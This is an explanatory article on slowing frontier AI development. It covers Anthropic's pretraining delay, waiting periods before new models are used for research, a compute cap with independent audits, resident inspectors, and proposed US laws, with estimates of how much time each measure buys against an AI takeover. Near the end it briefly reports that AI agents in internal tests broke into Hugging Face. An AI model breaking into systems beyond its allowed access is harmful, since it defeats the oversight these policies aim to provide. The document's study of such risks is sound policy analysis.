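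Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. In November it chose to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

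As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on more capable ones (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants all the leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

### How much time a delay buys

Members of the AI Futures Project and others who use its model of AI progress have estimated the effect of several such measures.

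| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| A 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| A 15% cap on compute for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

The first estimate, from Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is so small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can keep using the best model already deployed during the waiting periods, and that it is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would provide an extra year or two.

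*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the compute cap. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. The companies would then shift chips from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. This seems easier to enforce than a waiting period, because an auditor can count chips but would struggle to prove that nobody had used a new model for research. Larsen and Dean still expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

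All four estimates depend on forecasts of rapid progress. If the sceptics are right that no explosion is coming, the number of days hardly matters, though better security for the weights is still worth having. If the forecasts are right, the six-week delay will help mainly through the safety work Anthropic does in that time.

### Rules for everyone

Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast models improve, and what goes wrong inside AI companies. They argue that current reporting laws either don't properly cover a company's internal use of AI or don't specify what to measure. They also suggest outside inspectors could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period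 and prepare ways to pause automated research in particular data centres.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favourite, and that delays would postpone AI's benefits. A rule has to account for both dangers, but neither justifies leaving governments without reliable information.

Amodei's proposals for a law overlap with these. Lotz reports that he wants risk assessments, outside audits, inspectors with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's view that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But he considers Anthropic's standards far too low and thinks the company encourages others to race.

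Lifland objects that slowing down only American companies can't provide enough time. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, then resume as slowly as possible if China refused. The pause would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree, but the plan doesn't assume that researchers will find a safe method within a year or two.

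In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the world still lacks the tools to deliberately slow progress across all the companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. One signatory warned that a bad version of this could make things worse.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, but none had become law, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, somewhat like aircraft certification. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal tests, so a check before release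 would have come too late to stop them.

A third proposal, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. This comes closest to what Chan and colleagues suggest. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if AI progressed at twice the old pace, it would make three years' worth of progress in that time.
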